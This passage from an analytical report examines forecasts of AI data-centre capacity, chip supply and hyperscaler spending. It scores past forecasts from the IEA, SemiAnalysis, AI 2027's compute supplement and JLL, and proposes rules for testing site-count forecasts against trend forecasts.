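4. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the compute sold in late 2025. If its share of power stays the same, all designers together would fill about 40 GW.

With a lag of one quarter, these chips would go into use between about spring 2027 and spring 2028. Ontiveros and colleagues expect about 50 GW of new data-centre capacity in 2027, so the comparison suggests a surplus of halls, which fits their warning about chips. This support is weak because some of the 50 GW is for ordinary servers, each step in the conversion could be quite inaccurate, and Nvidia will buy some parts beyond its present commitments.

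Dollar commitments can rise without any increase in the number of chips. They grew by 40% in three months, mostly because of multiyear memory agreements, and SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by more than 25% in one quarter. Forecasters should therefore convert commitments into chip counts where possible and check whether prices explain the change.

TSMC makes the same comparison when it plans factories. UDN reports that TSMC sent teams to the United States to look at data-centre construction and power supplies, and that Wei found the cloud companies ready. TSMC also allows for possible building delays and memory shortages, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). If buildings fell far behind, TSMC could slow its expansion, which would limit a surplus of chips. But a factory takes years to plan and build, so the correction would come late.

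### Empty halls during a compute shortage

Suppose the world starts a year with 10 GW of AI data centres, all full of older chips. Developers open another 6 GW on schedule, but because of a memory shortage, chipmakers deliver only enough new chips for 4 GW.

| | IT power (GW) | Compute the halls could run (million H100-equivalents) | Compute of installed chips (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
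| Existing halls | 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| New halls | 6 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Total | 16 | 15.2 | 12.8 |

If users want 15 million H100-equivalents at current prices, they are short by 2.2 million, or about 15%, while 2 GW of halls stand empty. A forecast based on buildings would predict a small surplus.

The vacancy rate would depend on who held the empty halls. If landlords had built them without tenants, vacancy would be 12.5%, higher than at any date in CBRE's series since 2017, which would look like a glut. If cloud companies had leased them in advance, vacancy would be zero, and the companies would be paying rent on empty halls. GPU rental prices would rise in both cases because users would be competing for too few chips.

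Rising GPU prices aren't enough to identify what is limiting supply, because they would also rise if chips sat unused for lack of power. In this example, long delivery times and nearly empty storerooms would suggest a chip shortage.

There can therefore be a glut of data centres without a glut of compute. In the example, landlords might lose rent until more chips arrived, but AI developers would still have to ration computing. Someone who expected the empty halls to make compute cheap would misjudge both its price and the pace of AI development.

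A compute glut can also occur without spare buildings. If chipmakers filled all 16 GW and users wanted only 13 million H100-equivalents, 2.2 million would be surplus. Every hall would be leased and full of chips, so vacancy would still be zero, but GPU rental prices would fall.

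## How well have forecasts of the total buildout done?

Forecasters estimate how much capacity the whole industry will add by counting sites, extending past growth, or working back from what companies spend and how many chips factories can make.

### Three methods and how far ahead they see

Counting sites can forecast capacity only about two to three years ahead, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. These sites have 17 GW of capacity now and will have about 50 GW when complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The IEA expects the world to add about 90 GW for AI by 2030. Completing all 93 sites would add about 33 GW of that, and the rest would have to come from other sites, many of which don't exist yet.

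Forecasts that extrapolate past growth have no such limit, but small errors in the growth rate compound. A forecaster who assumes 20% annual growth when the true rate is 30% will be 8% too low after one year and 33% too low after five.

Spending and chip output can be used to forecast the buildout one to two years ahead. Large companies tell investors roughly what they will spend in the coming year, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start up, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The IEA also estimates that an AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including the computers. Goldman Sachs expects about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, which would pay for 20 to 25 GW at that cost. Epoch AI's site data suggest a similar figure. If builders kept up the pace of the first eight months, about 22 GW of IT power would open worldwide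 in 2026, though the total could be anywhere from 13 to 34 GW because Epoch AI's coverage is uncertain.

Some of the money spent in one year produces capacity only in later years. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, noted that four companies planned to spend about $600 billion that year. At current rental prices, that would rent nearly 50 GW for a year, far more than anyone expected to open. Patel suggested that some of the money was paying for later years' compute. The gap also exists because building capacity costs much more than renting it for a year.

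### Past forecasts, scored

Few public forecasts of the total buildout give a clear number for a date that has already passed. The best record is for capital spending. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gives Wall Street analysts' consensus forecasts from the start of 2024 and 2025, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the yearly totals to check them against.

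The IEA has made two electricity forecasts that can be scored at least roughly. In January 2024, its *Electricity 2024* report projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would use just over 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050. In April 2025, the IEA projected that electricity use by data centres alone would grow about 15% a year, from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030.

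The best-known dated predictions for AI compute come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), based its forecast on chip production. In March 2024, SemiAnalysis's *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* predicted that AI would need about 40 GW of IT power worldwide by 2026.

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Error |
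|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' spending in 2024: up about 20% | Start of 2024 | Up 56% | Level 23% too low |
| Hyperscalers' spending in 2025: up about 20% | Start of 2025 | Up 73% | Level 30% too low |
| Hyperscalers' spending in 2026: $527 billion | December 2025 | $777 billion (year not over) | 32% too low |
| IEA, data-centre electricity in 2025: about 477 TWh at steady growth | April 2025 | 485 TWh | 2% too low |
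| IEA, data centres and crypto in 2026: 800 TWh | January 2024 | About 730 TWh (estimate) | 10% too high |
| Dean, world AI compute at end-2025: 18 million H100-equivalents | April 2025 | 17.1 million | 5% too high |
| Dean, AI data-centre power in 2025: 15 GW | April 2025 | At least 25 GW | At least 40% too low |
| SemiAnalysis, AI IT power in 2026: 40 GW | March 2024 | About 40 GW (31–52) | Close to zero, but could be 23% too low or 29% too high |

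Several of these outcomes are estimates. The 2026 electricity figure assumes that data centres' use grows by 17% again and that crypto mining uses 160 TWh, as the IEA expected. The outcome for SemiAnalysis's forecast adds the 22 GW estimated for 2026 to about 17 GW for the chips sold by the end of 2025.

The IEA's small error for 2025 is not a great achievement, because more than a quarter of the year had passed when it published the forecast. In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. That forecast can't be scored yet, and an outcome within the range would be weak evidence of skill, because the top is 1.8 times the bottom.

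Forecasts of the buildout have been both too low and too high. Analysts underestimated spending every time, by a wide margin. The IEA's older electricity forecast was probably too high. Forecasts based on individual sites have also tended to be too optimistic, at least about dates, as with Epoch AI's five campuses. Forecasters therefore can't correct every outlook by raising it by a third.

### Why spending forecasts kept falling short

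The consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose so quickly that its date matters more than its source. In August 2025 analysts expected four of the companies to spend $402 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar. For the wider group that Goldman Sachs follows, the consensus was $465 billion at the start of the autumn earnings season and $527 billion by December. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports $667 billion after the next round of results, and the latest consensus is about $800 billion. In December Goldman Sachs had suggested, based on earlier technology booms, that spending could exceed the estimates by as much as $200 billion, which would still be less than the latest consensus.

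Analysts seem to have assumed each time that growth was about to slow. In December 2025 they expected it to fall from 75% a year to 25% by the end of 2026. Simply repeating the previous year's growth would have worked better in two years out of three:

| Year | Analysts' error | Error when repeating the previous year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −23% | −38% |
| 2025 | −30% | −9% |
| 2026 | −32% | −8% |

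The simple method did badly in 2024 because spending had fallen slightly in 2023. It would also fail in the year a boom ended, when the analysts' cautious forecasts would finally be right.

Analysts are again assuming that spending growth will slow. Vanguard's chart shows spending rising by about 42% in 2027, to $1.1 trillion, and then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending grew as fast in 2027 as in 2026, it would reach about $1.45 trillion. Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that the estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending has already risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, and that Goldman Sachs considers the consensus probably too conservative.

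Higher spending doesn't always mean more capacity. The IEA found that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so companies were paying much more for some of the same parts. A forecaster who predicted the number of gigawatts correctly could still have greatly underestimated spending. Goldman Sachs points out that the totals also include non-AI spending and leave out private companies and most of Asia.

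The IEA barely changed its outlook while forecasts of spending rose sharply. Its projection of data-centre electricity use in 2030 went from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh a year later. The planned projects it knew of would at least double the world's capacity if developers finished them all, but the IEA judged that shortages of memory, grid connections and electrical equipment would hold builders back. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) gives the newest projection, from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as 1,000 TWh, which is only 6% higher than the first.

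### AI 2027's compute predictions

Dean forecast that AI compute would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast multiplied two growth rates. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much work per unit of area, and factories, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would make 1.65 times as much chip area.

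AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Across all its measures, including AI's abilities and companies' valuations, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group was grading its own predictions, but outside figures support its finding on compute. Business Today (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2026.

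Two errors may have cancelled to produce that result. According to the Stanford report, compute is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, which implies a total of about 5 million H100-equivalents a year earlier. Dean started from 8.5 million and expected slower growth. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Dean counted any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. But if compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, the prediction of 40 million for the end of 2026 will be too low. Chip designers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Even if quarterly sales stayed at that level, the total would reach 35 million by the end of 2026.

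Dean's forecast of the amount of computing was about right, but the power forecast was much too low. Dean allowed 750 watts of data-centre power for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 GW by themselves, and in a separate estimate it multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include servers, networking and cooling. Together, these estimates imply at least 25 GW, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice Dean's figure.

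Dean also thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely before 2028, and expected AI chips to need at most about 40% of TSMC's advanced production in 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects AI to take 86% of production on the newest of TSMC's advanced lines. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Dean included an older generation of lines, but the risk was clearly greater than Dean thought.

### JLL's outlook a year later

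In mid-2025 JLL expected colocation capacity in North America to grow by 20% a year, from 15.5 GW to more than 42 GW in 2030. Batson noted that the market had grown at the same rate since 2017, so the forecast largely extended that trend, though JLL thought the pipeline supported it.

A year later, JLL's forecast looked far too low. North America had 19 GW of leased space at the end of 2025, and another 38 GW for lease was under construction by mid-2026. The total of 57 GW is a third more than JLL had expected by 2030, and most of it should be open well before then.

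Much of the difference arises because JLL added more than 40 markets between the two reports. In the established markets, leased space under construction was probably just under 9 GW in mid-2026. Adding that to the original 15.5 GW gives about 24.5 GW, which the market would reach at the end of 2027 if it grew by 20% a year. That total excludes capacity that opened between the two reports, so even these markets are probably growing faster than JLL expected. CBRE's eight primary markets grew by 34% in the year to mid-2026. JLL's outlook was too low whichever markets are counted, but by much less than the published totals suggest.

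### How much will open in 2027?

SemiAnalysis forecast that the world would add 43 GW in 2027. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter said on a podcast that this was too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW, on a "hunch". In October SemiAnalysis replied by raising its forecast to more than 50 GW.

Ontiveros and colleagues' main evidence is a count of 60 GW under construction. Forty campuses account for more than 24 GW due in 2027, and most of them are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. They also report that American hyperscalers are starting more construction than ever. Outsiders can check the photographs of the 40 sites but not the whole list.

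Those 40 sites strongly suggest that Gerstner's number is too low. At the end of July 2026, Epoch AI's five campuses had at most 88% of the capacity it had forecast for them. If the 40 sites also deliver 88% of the 24 GW expected from them, they will add 21 GW in 2027, and Gerstner will be right only if all the other sites in the world add just 4 GW. Even if half the 24 GW is late, the other sites would need to add only 13 GW to reach Gerstner's number, and SemiAnalysis tracks several hundred sites at an advanced stage.

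But in CBRE's markets, the capacity added each year since mid-2022 has equalled about 40 to 65% of the capacity under construction at the start of that year. At those rates, 60 GW under construction would add 24 to 39 GW in a year, short of 50 GW. SemiAnalysis may define construction more strictly than CBRE, in which case a larger share would open within the year. It also expects some builders to work unusually fast.

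SpaceX is the clearest case of such a builder. Barrientos reports in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power* that SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to add about 13 GW in 2027, although only about 3.6 GW was under construction. SpaceX recently added about 210 MW in 91 days at Colossus 2. To add 13 GW in a year, it would have to build at that pace at about 15 sites at once. If SemiAnalysis's worldwide total includes the 13 GW, nearly a fifth of that total depends on projects that SpaceX had not started.

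Spending forecasts point to a figure between the two. If AI investment worldwide grows by 42% in 2027, as analysts expect for the hyperscalers, it will reach about $1.4 trillion and pay for 28 to 35 GW. If analysts are again about 30% too low, the total would be $2 trillion, enough for 40 to 50 GW. SemiAnalysis's figure of 50 GW therefore requires spending to exceed the consensus by about as much as it did in 2025 and 2026. It may require less, because some of that capacity will be used for ordinary servers, which cost less, and companies can open halls in 2027 and fill them with chips later.

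A chip shortage could also make both sides partly right. The IEA cites analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. If they are right, builders might finish 40 GW or more of data-centre capacity while only about 25 GW of new AI servers came online. On present evidence, 30 to 40 GW of new data-centre capacity seems more likely than either 25 or 50.

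### Outlooks for 2030

The IEA expects slower growth than SemiAnalysis does. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts global data-centre capacity at 120 GW today and projects about another 120 GW by 2030, or roughly 30 GW a year. If builders added 50 GW in 2027 alone, they would complete over 40% of that increase.

The SemiAnalysis and IEA figures may measure different things. Ontiveros and colleagues describe 50 GW as roughly the entire world market up to 2024, while JLL's estimate of existing capacity is about twice as large. SemiAnalysis probably leaves out many small or old data centres that the IEA includes. Some of these will close, which would lower the IEA's net growth but not SemiAnalysis's count of new sites.

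McKinsey's forecast for the United States is higher still relative to the IEA's. ITPro reports that McKinsey expects American data centres to need 121 GW of IT power in 2030, after growth of about 27% a year. That is half of the IEA's implied world total of 240 GW. JLL estimates that the United States had about 45% of the world's capacity, so the two forecasts are close if the IEA also counts IT power. If the IEA counts facility power, McKinsey's forecast is equivalent to 145 to 170 GW with normal overheads, or 60 to 70% of the world total, and the American share would have to rise well above 45% for both forecasts to be right.

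McKinsey forecasts demand, whereas the IEA forecasts how many gigawatts of capacity developers will build. Both could be right and the United States could still be short of data centres. McKinsey expects growth to slow from the 27% rate after 2030, as owners replace old equipment with chips that do more work per watt.

### Have site counts beaten a simple trend?

There is little evidence that forecasts of the total buildout have done well. In CBRE's primary markets, a forecast based on capacity under construction was closer than one based on past growth in only three years out of seven, although an average of the two did better than either. The capacity on SynMax's saved list was about 10% higher than the capacity that opened, but SynMax's published test did not include a trend forecast for comparison. SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecast of the AI total looks good so far, but it is a single forecast,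 and the actual total is uncertain by a quarter or more.

Site counts should be most useful when growth changes suddenly. A forecaster extending a trend learns of a slowdown only after openings have fallen, while a count of sites shows fewer foundations a year or more earlier, as CBRE's figures did before the 2020 slowdown.

The trend method has its own weakness, which is that the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. If the world's 120 GW of data-centre capacity grows by 17% in 2027, as data-centre electricity use did in 2025, builders will add about 20 GW. AI capacity alone seems to have grown from about 17 to 40 GW in 2026, and the same percentage growth in 2027 would add about 50 GW. Because Epoch AI's coverage is uncertain, the second estimate could be anywhere from 23 to 100 GW. Both Gerstner and SemiAnalysis could therefore claim that the trend supported them.

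A fair test would need rules that both methods follow:

1. On a fixed date, save the site list and use it, with the usual allowances for late and unlisted projects, to forecast the total 12 and 24 months later.
2. On the same day, save a trend forecast that uses only figures already published. Choose the series and the growth period in advance.
3. Define the outcome before it is known, including the area covered, the unit of power and what counts as open. The final count must include sites that were missing from the original list.
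4. Score both forecasts, and their average, against that outcome.
5. Repeat the test every year and for separate regions, since one worldwide total a year would take decades to give a clear answer.

Forecasts should be scored on added capacity rather than total capacity, because only the additions are uncertain. Suppose the world has 40 GW of AI data centres, the trend forecast is 60 GW and the forecast from counting sites is 52 GW. If the total turns out to be 50 GW, the forecasts of the total are 20% and 4% too high. But the forecasts of additions were 20 GW and 12 GW, which are 100% and 20% above the 10 GW actually added.

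Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025, so anyone who saved a copy then can already run a 12-month test. That version had only 13 American sites, so the allowance for unlisted projects matters more than the list. The September 2026 version covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and would allow much better tests in September 2027 and September 2028.
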